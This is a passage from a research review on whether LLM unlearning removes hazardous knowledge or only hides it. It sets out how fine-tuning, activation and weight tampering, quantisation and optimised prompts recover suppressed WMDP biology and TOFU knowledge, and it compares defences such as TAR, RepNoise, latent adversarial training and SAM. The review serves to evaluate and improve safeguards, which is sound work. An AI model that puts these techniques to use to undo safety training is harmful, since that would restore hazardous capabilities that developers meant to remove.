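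Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, provide further evidence that relearning text need not contain the answers. They had models forget ten TOFU authors and then fine-tuned them on questions about other authors. These questions had the same form as the test questions, such as asking for the full name of an author born in a given city on a given date. This restored the forgotten authors' exact names more reliably than other facts about them. In the Harry Potter task, even meaningless filler text, which cannot teach a model anything about the books, restored answers about as well as text about the books.

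Yoon and colleagues conclude that sentence form matters more than topic. In Hu and colleagues' WMDP experiment, by contrast, gibberish did not restore the model's performance. Multiple-choice accuracy was 25.05% with it and 24.67% without. Yoon and colleagues think earlier comparisons were unfair because some texts were longer and so gave the model more training. They also found that rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made this kind of relearning much less effective, so some of the weakness came from how researchers had applied the unlearning methods.

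Attacks that leave the weights unchanged seem less open to this objection, because the model learns nothing new. Feng and colleagues dispute this for optimised prompts. A string of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, and they estimate that encoding enough answers to match the accuracy Łucki and colleagues reached on WMDP's biology questions would take about 1,430 bits. In principle, the string could hold those answers. But Łucki and colleagues optimised their string on only six questions, and it is hard to see how it could have picked up the answers to more than a thousand others.

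To show that an optimised string can carry answers into a model, Feng and colleagues overfitted a small Llama model to the WMDP biology questions, optimised a string on that model using seven questions, and gave the string to the version that had not been overfitted. That version's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have supplied answers, but it may also have helped the model use what it already knew. Testing the string on a model that certainly lacked the knowledge would have been cleaner.

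The speed of the attacks is another reason to doubt that they taught the models much. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts about hazardous biology out of the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. Those models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the same subject. Łucki and colleagues needed ten samples from the retain set to bring RMU almost back to its original score. The comparison is rough because the models and training formats differ, but the gap is far too large for quick learning to explain.

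Premise 2 therefore holds well enough to show that RMU left most of the biology knowledge in place. It also holds for the exact names and book titles in TOFU. It gives weaker support for precise figures such as 88%, because no one has measured how much of that accuracy a model without the knowledge could reach.

### The strongest current version of the verdict

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make the most forceful case against current methods in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They find in their review that fine-tuning attacks have consistently undone the best safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps. Developers of new defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack those defences, the longest resistance Casper and colleagues know of is several hundred steps. Methods that do resist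 attack tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. They raise the possibility that, once a model has learned some kinds of knowledge, later training can never deeply remove them.

These findings concern resistance to tampering rather than removal of knowledge, but the distinction may matter little to developers who publish their weights. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how hard it would be for an attacker to get suitable training data.

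In their review, Casper and colleagues are more cautious about whether the methods tested so far represent unlearning in general. They list several other approaches, including pruning, adding noise to activations and training against simulated attacks, and note that no benchmark has yet compared all of them thoroughly. They also suggest that tamper-resistance training might work better if it ran for much longer or took place during the model's original training.

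## How much the verdict depends on the attack

Premise 1 is that attacks restore most of the performance that unlearning removed. Whether this is true depends on the attack, even for the same models. Che and colleagues offer the clearest evidence, because they ran eleven attacks on 65 models that had unlearned hazardous biology.

### Prompts against tampering

Sixty-four of the models are the versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Che and colleagues saved when they compared eight unlearning methods. The developers of TAR, one of the eight, had already released the remaining model. The comparison included gradient difference, RMU, RepNoise, representation rerouting (circuit breakers) and four newer methods. RMU+LAT adds simulated attacks on the model's activations to RMU training. ELM trains the model to imitate someone with no expertise in the subject, TAR trains it against simulated fine-tuning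 attacks, and PB&J removes directions in the model's activations that matter most for the forget set.

Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. Two used gradients to search for a string that would help the attack, one used the model's token probabilities, one had another language model propose and refine additions, and one added a handwritten prefix. The other six tampered with the model itself. Two shifted its activations, one pruned 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text or biology papers. The fine-tuning was brief. Che and colleagues give limits of 16 steps and 128 examples, although their appendix also lists runs of 25 to 50 steps on 400 examples.

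The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the version of each method with the best unlearning score. Fluency is the MT-Bench conversation grade, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt-based attack | Best tampering attack | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
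| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

For representation rerouting, the best prompt-based attack raised accuracy only from 0.26 to 0.28, which could be chance. The best tampering attack raised it to 0.66, restoring about 90% of the lost accuracy. Across the eight methods, prompts restored at most 30% of the lost accuracy, while tampering restored at least 70% for every method except TAR. Premise 1 is therefore true of the tampering attacks but not of these prompts.

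The TAR model reached only 0.36, but it could barely produce fluent text. The gradient difference model's fluency was about as badly damaged, and it still returned to 0.67, so losing fluency doesn't necessarily make a model hard to attack.

Tampering also took little compute. A single training step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The gradient-based prompt searches ran the model thousands of times and achieved much less.

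The low scores in the prompt column deserve limited weight. Across the 65 models, the prompt-based attacks tended to succeed and fail together, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, so five failures are weaker evidence than five independent failures would be. Łucki and colleagues had also raised their RMU version of Zephyr-7B to 53.9% with an optimised string, whereas the best prompt in the newer comparison raised RMU only to 0.34. The two teams used different models and searches, and either difference could explain the gap.

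As a partial check, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute contributed a prompt-based attack that the other authors could not see. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers had matched or beaten every public prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 models. It matched or beat the Institute's attack on 60. So a new prompt can occasionally beat fine-tuning, but fine-tuning is usually the harder test. This comparison covers only the relative strength of the attacks, and it doesn't establish that the rerouted model would stay near 0.28 against a better prompt.

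Other papers report a similar contrast. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), RMU and TAR held up against simple changes to the prompt, but ELM's accuracy rose to 57.3% when irrelevant Hindi text came before the question. ELM also had the largest rise under prompts in the table above. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that resists four kinds of prompt-based and output-based attack on TOFU, but weakens when an attacker fine-tunes the model on the forget set. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) also found that relearning did much more damage than prompts.

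The prompt column matters for a developer who offers a model only through a chat service. The rerouted model would answer hazardous questions hardly better than by guessing, and its fluency would be almost unchanged. If the developer publishes the weights, the relevant column is tampering, where the same model regained nearly everything it had lost. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) concludes more generally that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can reverse its unlearning with very little fine-tuning.

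### Relearning the subject or training on something else

In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) separated two kinds of fine-tuning, relearning on text from the forget set and ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. They applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again with WMDP's biology material. The relearning attack trained for 100 steps on about 400 passages. The unrelated tasks were maths word problems, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning on each task ran for 250 steps in batches of 32, or about 8,000 examples.

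Relearning usually restored more knowledge than unrelated training did, despite using a twentieth as many examples. But the ranking of the unlearning methods depended on the kind of training. Gradient difference and NPO resisted relearning better than RMU and representation rerouting did, whereas RMU resisted unrelated training better than NPO did.

Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, with these accuracies on hazardous questions:

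| | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| After training on maths problems | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| After training on sentence inference | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| After training on film reviews | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| After relearning on the forget set | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Training on sentence inference restored the NPO model as fully as training on biology text did, probably because NPO had broken the model. After unlearning, the NPO model solved none of the maths problems, while the RMU model solved 90% of them. If much of the NPO model's low biology score came from general damage, almost any training that repaired the damage would raise the score. Sentence inference is unrelated to biology and can't have taught it to the model, so the recovery is also good evidence that the knowledge had survived.

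RMU appears robust when the model is fine-tuned only on the three unrelated tasks, but appears to fail almost completely when it is fine-tuned only on the forget set, so testing with one kind of fine-tuning is not enough.

Storing the weights at lower precision also gave mixed results. With NPO, it recovered some knowledge of forgotten books on MUSE, a benchmark in which models forget books or news articles, but did not recover hazardous knowledge on WMDP. Cutting the Llama models to four bits per weight left WMDP accuracy at 0.28 for NPO and changed it from 0.27 to 0.26 for RMU. When Fan and colleagues tried lower precision on MUSE, the NPO model's score on questions about the forgotten books rose from 2.1 to 30.3 out of 100.

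Even without an attack, the form of the question affects how much knowledge a model appears to retain. Fan and colleagues had the models answer WMDP questions in their own words and used a separate language model to judge whether the correct answer followed from each reply. The original model succeeded on 70% of the questions. ELM, which did no better than guessing on multiple choice in the earlier table, still succeeded on 38%. RMU succeeded on 16% and NPO on 2%. Without results from a model that never learned the subject, it is hard to say how many of those successes were guesses.

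NPO's 2% is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that can no longer write coherently will fail at open questions whatever it knows. In one example, the NPO model repeated a meaningless fragment. Its internal scores for all four answer letters had dropped to similarly low values, whereas RMU had mostly changed the order of the scores. Fan and colleagues suggest that the same loss of ability may explain why NPO and gradient difference resisted optimised prompts better than RMU and representation rerouting did.

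### Recovery through sentence form

An attacker using harmless text must also choose which text to use. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR that grades such text by how close its topic is to the forgotten material. For Harry Potter, it includes passages about the character, passages about wizards and magic in general, and meaningless filler. On this account, recovery depends mainly on how close the topic is. Yoon and colleagues, who found that sentence form matters more than topic, tested the two explanations against each other on TOFU.

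They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one string into another:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer string}}$$

The forgotten questions asked for authors' full names. Training on questions about the same authors' genres or awards, which had an average similarity of 0.23 to the forgotten questions, restored none of the names, even after 47 steps. Training on questions asking for other authors' names, which had an average similarity of 0.45, restored 80% of the forgotten names after 23 steps and 70% after 47.

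Yoon and colleagues ran the same training on a model whose earlier training data didn't include the forgotten authors. It produced none of the names, so the relearning text hadn't supplied them.

The reason seems to be that unlearning had mostly suppressed the model's tendency to begin the answer. An answer in TOFU consists of a stock opening, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. During unlearning, the loss rose faster on the stock words than on the names. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on other authors' names restores the same opening, and the model then produces the forgotten name.

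They found a similar effect with a passage from a biochemistry review in WMDP's forget set. They replaced the passage's key terms with nonsense, so that enzymes became caravans and cell types became kayaks, and fine-tuned an unlearned model on the result. After about 24 steps, the model answered questions about the original passage almost as well as it had before unlearning, even though the nonsense text contained none of the answers. The test had only five questions.

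This would explain why rewording the forget set before unlearning makes such relearning less effective. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase each forgotten question in a different style, which lowered the similarity between the forget set and the relearning text from 0.45 to 0.22. They then unlearned the rephrased questions with gradient ascent. After 50 unlearning steps, no forgotten name reappeared during relearning. Supplying the opening words still extracted 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps, but none after more steps.

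This method required less unlearning, so it did less damage to the model. The model's average score on the retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after ordinary unlearning. Rephrasing with Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, worked nearly as well.

This is good evidence that the forget set's narrow wording caused some of the failures that researchers had attributed to unlearning itself, but weaker evidence that rephrasing removes knowledge. The result comes mainly from one method and about ten names. The model had learned those names by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge learned this way is the easiest to remove. The relearning text also kept the old wording, which an attacker could vary.

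### Reapplying the edit after an attack

A provider that sells fine-tuning gives customers a powerful attack on unlearning but keeps the weights. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use that advantage.

Their method, K-FADE, tries to raise the loss on the forget set while changing the model's other outputs as little as possible. Whereas gradient difference works from small batches of text, K-FADE first estimates, over the whole retain set, how much each small change to the weights would alter the model's outputs. If $d$ is a change to the weights, the resulting change in outputs, measured by KL divergence, is roughly

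$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} G\, d$$

where $G$ is a matrix called the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The method then updates the weights $w$ to

$$w + \eta\, G^{-1} \nabla L(S_F, w)$$

where $\nabla L(S_F, w)$ is the direction that raises the forget-set loss fastest and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Multiplying by $G^{-1}$ shrinks the update in directions that would disturb the retained text and enlarges it in directions that would not. The full matrix would have a row and a column for every weight, so McKinney and colleagues use a compact approximation.

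Eight of these steps lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, about as far as RMU and ELM did. Its MMLU score fell from 58.4% to 57.2%. On 30,000 everyday instructions, K-FADE changed the model's output probabilities a little over half as much as the next best method, RMU.

This precision did not make the unlearning durable. McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned the K-FADE, RMU and ELM models for 200 steps on Wikipedia text, on non-hazardous biology papers, or on a small part of the forget set. Nearly all the lost biology accuracy came back. K-FADE was the most resistant to fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, but fine-tuning on the biology papers undid its unlearning. None of the three methods was robust, but newer ones may be. *RepSelect* (2026) reports a method that withstands fine-tuning.

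Training on Wikipedia text fully reversed RMU's unlearning here, whereas training on the unrelated tasks that Fan and colleagues used barely affected it. Encyclopaedia prose looks more like a biology paper than a labelled film review does, so sentence form might explain the difference, but the models and training settings also differed.

The more useful result came after the attack. McKinney and colleagues saved the difference between the unlearned weights and the original ones, then added it to the fine-tuned model:

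$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (w_{\text{unlearned}} - w_{\text{original}})$$

This lowered biology accuracy again, even in models that had been trained directly on the forget set. It restored only part of the original effect, but K-FADE's saved edit worked better than those from RMU and ELM. Reapplying an edit takes only one addition per weight, so a provider could easily do it after every customer's fine-tuning job. A customer who knew about the edit might choose training data to counteract it. The provider can't reapply the edit to a copy of the weights that someone has downloaded.

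### Why one successful attack is enough

A defender of the obfuscation verdict can accept all these differences between attacks, because a single successful extraction refutes complete removal, however many other attacks fail. Tampering recovered the rerouted model's biology knowledge, so the knowledge was still there, and the model's score of 0.28 under prompts shows only that it was hard to reach by prompting.

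This reply is right, as long as the successful attack did not supply the knowledge. Some attacks may do so. *SoK* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that soft-token attacks, which feed the model optimised vectors in place of words, cannot reliably audit unlearning. This objection is much weaker against the single step of fine-tuning on 64 harmless biology passages, which could hardly have taught a model enough to gain 25 points on questions about hazardous biology.

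Failed attacks prove much less than successful ones, especially if the attacker chose poor settings. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that recovery depends heavily on the learning rate, the optimiser and access to the forgotten examples, and that some settings recover nothing from any model.

The reply applies to only part of the verdict, however, because unlearning may still have removed some of the knowledge. For example, the strongest tampering attack raised the RMU model's score only to 0.57, well below the original 0.70. RMU may have destroyed the missing knowledge, or a longer attack might have recovered it.

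The reply also doesn't settle whether unlearning is useful in practice. Knowledge that is merely hard to reach may be safe enough in a model behind a chat service, at least until someone finds a better prompt, but not in a model that anyone can download.

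## Unlearning trained against simulated attackers

Gradient difference, NPO and RMU train a model to do badly on the forget set, but their losses don't account for later fine-tuning. Several other methods simulate an attack during unlearning, measure how much knowledge it recovers, and adjust the weights so that the same attack would recover less. The idea comes from adversarial training, which makes classifiers harder to fool by training them on deliberately misleading inputs. If any unlearning methods do more than hide knowledge, these should be good candidates, because their designers had in mind the attacks that suggest unlearning only hides it.

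### How TAR works

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most elaborate of these methods, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It begins with ordinary unlearning, which they applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This stage resembles RMU, but it pushes activations towards random vectors at every layer, with a different one for each token.

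The second stage repeats these steps 750 times:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would. For biology, the copy trains on biology texts from the forget set, sometimes after some training on the retain set.
2. At several points along the way, measure how the copy predicts other biology texts, which the simulated attacker did not use. The loss is lowest when the copy gives every possible next token the same probability.
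3. Calculate which change to the copy's weights would reduce this loss, and make that change to the original model instead.
4. In the same update, keep the model's predictions on the retain set accurate and its activations there close to their earlier values.

If $w$ stands for the weights, the whole procedure tries to minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(w))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(w)$$

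where $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the loss from step 2, the average runs over the simulated attacks, and the two $\lambda$ settings balance resistance against general performance.

Step 3 is an approximation. An exact calculation would have to trace how a small change to $w$ alters each of the 64 training steps and therefore where the attack ends up, which would take far too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift that would move the weights by the same amount from any nearby starting point. A change that helps at the end of the attack should then also help at the start.

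The choice of loss in step 2 mattered a lot. Earlier work had rewarded the model when the attacker's error was high. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply during the attacker's first few steps and then quickly fell again. Rewarding evenly spread predictions kept the error high throughout the simulated attack.

### Which attackers succeeded

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology version against 26 fine-tuning attackers, running each three times. The attacks lasted 500 steps, nearly eight times as long as the simulated ones, and varied in their data, optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes. Average accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 28.1% to 35.2%. Under the same attacks, RMU's accuracy rose from 31.2% to 64.9%, not far below the undefended model's 70.5%. TAR averaged 27.1% on chemistry and 28.6% on cybersecurity after attacks by 24 attackers in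 each subject. A model trained only through the first stage averaged 61.6% on biology after the attacks, so nearly all of the resistance came from training against simulated attackers.

The 35.2% average includes some successful attacks, and is roughly what four complete recoveries and 22 complete failures would produce. Tamirisa and colleagues report that most attackers did little better than chance, but that resistance varied against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest alone. It also varied against fine-tuning at some learning rates that the simulated attackers had not used. The simulated attackers had always trained all the weights, at one of two learning rates, so TAR was weakest where the real attack differed from its training. Most of the test was close to that training, since 20 of the 26 attackers used a collection of biology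 texts that had also supplied the simulated attacks.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. An earlier version of TAR was trained without a simulated attacker that combined the forget and retain sets, and attacks of that kind raised its accuracy to 58.7%. Adding such an attacker to the training cut this to 29.7% and lowered the average accuracy over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as a sign that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. This is encouraging for future models, but developers can't patch weights that people have already downloaded.

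### Running the same attacks again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of TAR's own attacks with its developers' code. They ran each attack five times for 1,000 steps, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training texts. The scores TAR's developers had reported fell within the range of these runs. But for all three attacks, the best run exceeded 60% accuracy, close to that of the original model, and an attacker who failed at first could try again with another seed.

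The TAR model produced extremely large gradients at the start of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues suspect that some runs failed because the resulting updates damaged the model so badly that it could not learn much afterwards. A gentler start avoided the problem and recovered most of the accuracy every time.

This explanation fits Tamirisa and colleagues' own observation that when TAR kept accuracy on hazardous questions low after an attack, accuracy on general questions was low too. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem. That is a reasonable view of security, but a broken model's low score is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

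Fine-tuning on TAR's own retain set largely restored the biology score, which is the best evidence that the knowledge was still there. TAR's developers had chosen those texts as safe to keep, so they should not have taught the model the hazardous material. Qi and colleagues also recovered knowledge from the first public version of TAR without changing its weights. When they put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and graded the written answers, accuracy was above 45%, compared with about 25% on the standard test.

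Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, accepted much of this criticism. They found that the first version's retain set contained a lot of forget-set material, cleaned the set, and released a second version without the chat-format weakness. Qi and colleagues ran their repeated attacks on this second version. Tamirisa and colleagues also confirmed that results varied with the order of the data, and traced this to a software fault. The fault meant that TAR had already seen every data order in their original tests during training, so the tests were easier than they seemed.

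The original paper reported resistance for up to 5,000 steps, but the February 2025 revision reports it for hundreds. In five repeats of one attack with different data orders, TAR held reliably for 500 steps and became unpredictable between 500 and 1,000. This is consistent with the results of Qi and colleagues, who trained for 1,000 steps. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning remains an exception to TAR's resistance even within hundreds of steps.

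Training for resistance also greatly reduced general performance. TAR's developers measured a fall in general accuracy from 67.3% to 54.7%. Qi and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and found much worse damage in the second version. Its score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on maths word problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on programming problems. It often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless questions, such as what microbiology is. This damage also makes TAR's resistance to tampering in Che and colleagues' comparison less impressive.

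*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similarly sceptical conclusion about defences against fine-tuning in open-weight models.

### Attacks on activations

TAR takes a lot of compute because every update requires a simulated fine-tuning run. Latent adversarial training uses an attacker that needs less compute and changes the model's activations instead of its weights. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) could do each unlearning run on a single GPU in under 12 hours.

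Let $f$ be the part of the model that turns a text $x$ into activations, and $g$ the part that turns those activations into predictions. The simulated attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the model produce an unwanted output $\tilde{y}$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

In unlearning, $\tilde{y}$ is the forget-set text, so the attacker changes the model's activations to try to bring back the suppressed knowledge. The developer then continues the unlearning with this change in place. The developer hopes that if the model fails on the forget set even when the attacker pushes its activations towards the right answer, it has lost some of the knowledge as well as the tendency to answer.

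Sheshadri and colleagues added latent adversarial training to gradient ascent and RMU on Zephyr-7B. They tested it by fine-tuning the model repeatedly on two examples from the forget set, for up to 20 steps. This closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models without latent adversarial training, and still closed 59.9% with it.

The improvement from latent adversarial training is also uncertain. After relearning, RMU scored 50.3% on the biology questions and the version with latent adversarial training scored 43.0%, but with only three runs of each, the standard errors were 5.8 and 7.4 points. A later comparison by Che and colleagues found no benefit. Their best tampering attack restored a larger share of RMU's lost accuracy with latent adversarial training than without it.

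### Flattening the loss around the unlearned model

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, simulate an attacker who changes the weights, but without running a fine-tuning attack. They assume that the attacker can move the weights a short distance in any direction, and train the model to withstand the worst such move:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\ \ell_f(w + \delta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(w)$$

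Here $\delta$ is the change to the weights, $\rho$ limits its size, $\ell_f$ is the forget loss, which is low when unlearning has worked, and $\ell_r$ is the retain loss. The inner problem has a simple approximate solution, which is to move the full distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest:

$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{\nabla \ell_f(w)}{\|\nabla \ell_f(w)\|}$$

Each training step therefore computes $\delta^*$, calculates the forget-loss gradient at the shifted weights $w + \delta^*$, and uses that gradient to update $w$. For small $\rho$, this roughly amounts to adding $\rho\,\|\nabla \ell_f(w)\|$ to the forget loss, which penalises steepness. The model should then settle in a flat region, where small weight changes have little effect on the unlearning. The technique, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), was originally a way to help models generalise to new data.

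Fan and colleagues added SAM to three unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B and then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on a few samples from WMDP's biology forget set. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, and general accuracy on MMLU before the attack.

| Method | MMLU | Before attack | 20 samples, one pass | 20 samples, three passes | 60 samples, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
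| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 41% | 55% |
| Gradient difference | 43% | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 47% | 56% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% |

SAM made models unlearned with NPO and gradient difference much more resistant to fine-tuning on 20 samples, but fine-tuning on 60 restored most of the lost accuracy. Even 60 is few compared with the up to 1,000 samples that Łucki and colleagues used. SAM may have failed at 60 partly because the weight change it simulates is so small. Fan and colleagues set $\rho$, the size of that change, to 0.01, whereas a fine-tuning step that shifted each of seven billion weights by only a hundred-thousandth would move the model a distance of about 0.8.

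SAM helped RMU very little. Fan and colleagues think this is because RMU changes only three layers, while the attacker can change every layer. The two methods that gained most had also lost much more general ability, measured against the original Zephyr-7B's MMLU score of about 58%. When Fan and colleagues attacked NPO with an optimised prompt, SAM appeared to give complete protection, but one of the protected model's published replies is a single letter repeated. Some of the apparent robustness to prompts may therefore be due to the model losing its ability to write.

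The results on copyrighted text were also modest. Relearning raised a model's score for reproducing BBC news articles from zero to 56.6 after unlearning with NPO alone, and to 51.5 after unlearning with NPO and SAM. Before unlearning, the model scored 58.3.

### Turning harmful activations into noise

RepNoise does not simulate an attack at all, but it has the same aim. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from a theoretical estimate of how likely fine-tuning is to take a model from its current weights to harmful behaviour. They argue that the best way to lower this probability is to reduce the information that the model's activations carry about harmful text. Their loss has three parts:

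$$L = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The first part is the model's error on harmless text, which training keeps low. The middle part measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise at each layer. The last part is the model's error on harmful text, which training increases, as in gradient difference.

Rosati and colleagues mainly wanted to stop attackers from retraining Llama-2-7B-chat to answer harmful questions. To test this, they fine-tuned the model on up to 10,000 harmful question-answer pairs at three learning rates, and a classifier scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. The attack raised the ordinary model's score from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74. The model trained with RepNoise scored only 0.12 or 0.13 after the attack. A version trained without the noise term scored at least 0.70, so the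 noise term was essential.

The defence held only under narrow conditions. Qi and colleagues found that the original code always presented the fine-tuning data in the same order. When they shuffled the data and ran each attack five times, the worst runs at two of the three learning rates made the RepNoise model about as harmful as the undefended one. Attacks run with a more widely used training program broke the defence more consistently. As Qi and colleagues acknowledge, RepNoise's developers had already noted that high learning rates could overcome it.

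In another test, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's readiness to answer harmful questions. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that RepNoise removes information, partly because RepNoise's theory concerns activations, while Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of weights. A model's activations on harmful text may be pure noise even though a small change to its weights would make them useful again.

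Tests on factual knowledge support the same conclusion. Deeb and Roger's held-out relearning test recovered knowledge from a model trained with RepNoise, and Che and colleagues' best tampering attack restored most of the biology accuracy that RepNoise had removed.

### Resistance within a budget

Qi and colleagues compare these defences to safes. One common rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of ordinary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful to a buyer even though it doesn't mean that the safe is empty or that no one could ever open it. The claim that TAR usually resists 500 steps of full fine-tuning is similar, and it seems to be true for many attacks. By contrast, one of the older unlearning methods that Tamirisa and colleagues tested failed in fewer than 20 steps.

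But the evidence for TAR and RepNoise favours the view that knowledge remained in the weights. Harmless or supposedly harmless data brought back what both methods had suppressed, and no one has explained how that data could have taught the models so much. The evidence is less direct for latent adversarial training and SAM, because their relearning tests used samples from the forget set. Still, two examples can't have taught a model much of the biology that WMDP tests.

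How much the extra effort is worth depends on who might attack. TAR may stop people from removing its protection by accident. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biology version on economics texts, its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But a determined attacker with a copy of the weights can keep trying and only has to succeed once. If one run in five succeeds, that attacker needs about five runs on average, so developers should care more about the best attack than about the average one.

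A company that sells fine-tuning but keeps its weights private is in a better position because it controls the fine-tuning. It can limit the number of steps, fix the learning rate and refuse parameter-efficient fine-tuning to keep customers within the conditions that TAR has withstood. But few customers would want the model that TAR currently produces. Reducing $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 4 to 1 raised general accuracy from 54.7% to 62.5%, though it also weakened the defence, raising average accuracy after attack from 35.2% to 39.9%. That looks like a good trade, although general accuracy is still almost five points below the original model's.

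## Unlearning confined to representations specific to the forgotten facts

The conclusion that unlearning only hides knowledge depends on the assumption that the methods researchers have attacked represent unlearning in general (premise 3). Sondej and Yang (2025) give the strongest reason to doubt this in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They argue that older methods mostly damage representations (patterns of activation) that the model also uses for harmless text. Fine-tuning on similar text repairs those representations, and the model can then use the forgotten facts again.

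This explanation supports the verdict that the older methods only hide knowledge, because it implies that the facts remained in the weights. Sondej and Yang dispute only that every method must fail in the same way. If they are right, a method that changed only the representations specific to a fact would leave little for an attacker to repair by training on other facts.

### Why unlearning Paris also damages Madrid

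A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by losing the link between France and Paris, but also by losing the meaning of "capital" or the expectation that an answer follows "is". Sondej and Yang calculated the weight change that would unlearn this sentence in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, and compared it with the change for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". The two changes had a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For a different kind of fact, such as that diamond contains carbon, the similarity was about 0.1.

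This overlap comes from the way a model learns. Each token in a training text contributes a change to a weight matrix that is the product of two vectors:

$$\Delta W \propto g\,a^{\top}$$

Here $a$ is the activation entering that part of the model, and $g$ is the gradient at its output, which gives the direction the output should move. For another text with activation $b$, the same change moves the output by an amount proportional to $a \cdot b$, so unlearning one text affects the other more when their activations have more in common.

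As a simplified example, suppose the France sentence produces 10 units of activation along a direction common to all sentences about capitals and 1 unit along a direction specific to France. The Spain sentence produces the same 10 common units and 1 unit specific to Spain. Unlearning the France sentence then has an effect of 10 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 101 on France and 10 × 10 = 100 on Spain. Removing the common direction from the update reduces the effect to 1 on France and zero on Spain, so the update has to be larger to have much effect on France.

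### Filtering the update

CIR applies this idea to a model's MLP modules, the parts of each layer that researchers think store most factual knowledge. It works as follows:

1. Run the forget set through the model and record the activations entering each module and the gradients at its output.
2. Calculate the average of these vectors and their principal components, the directions along which they vary most.
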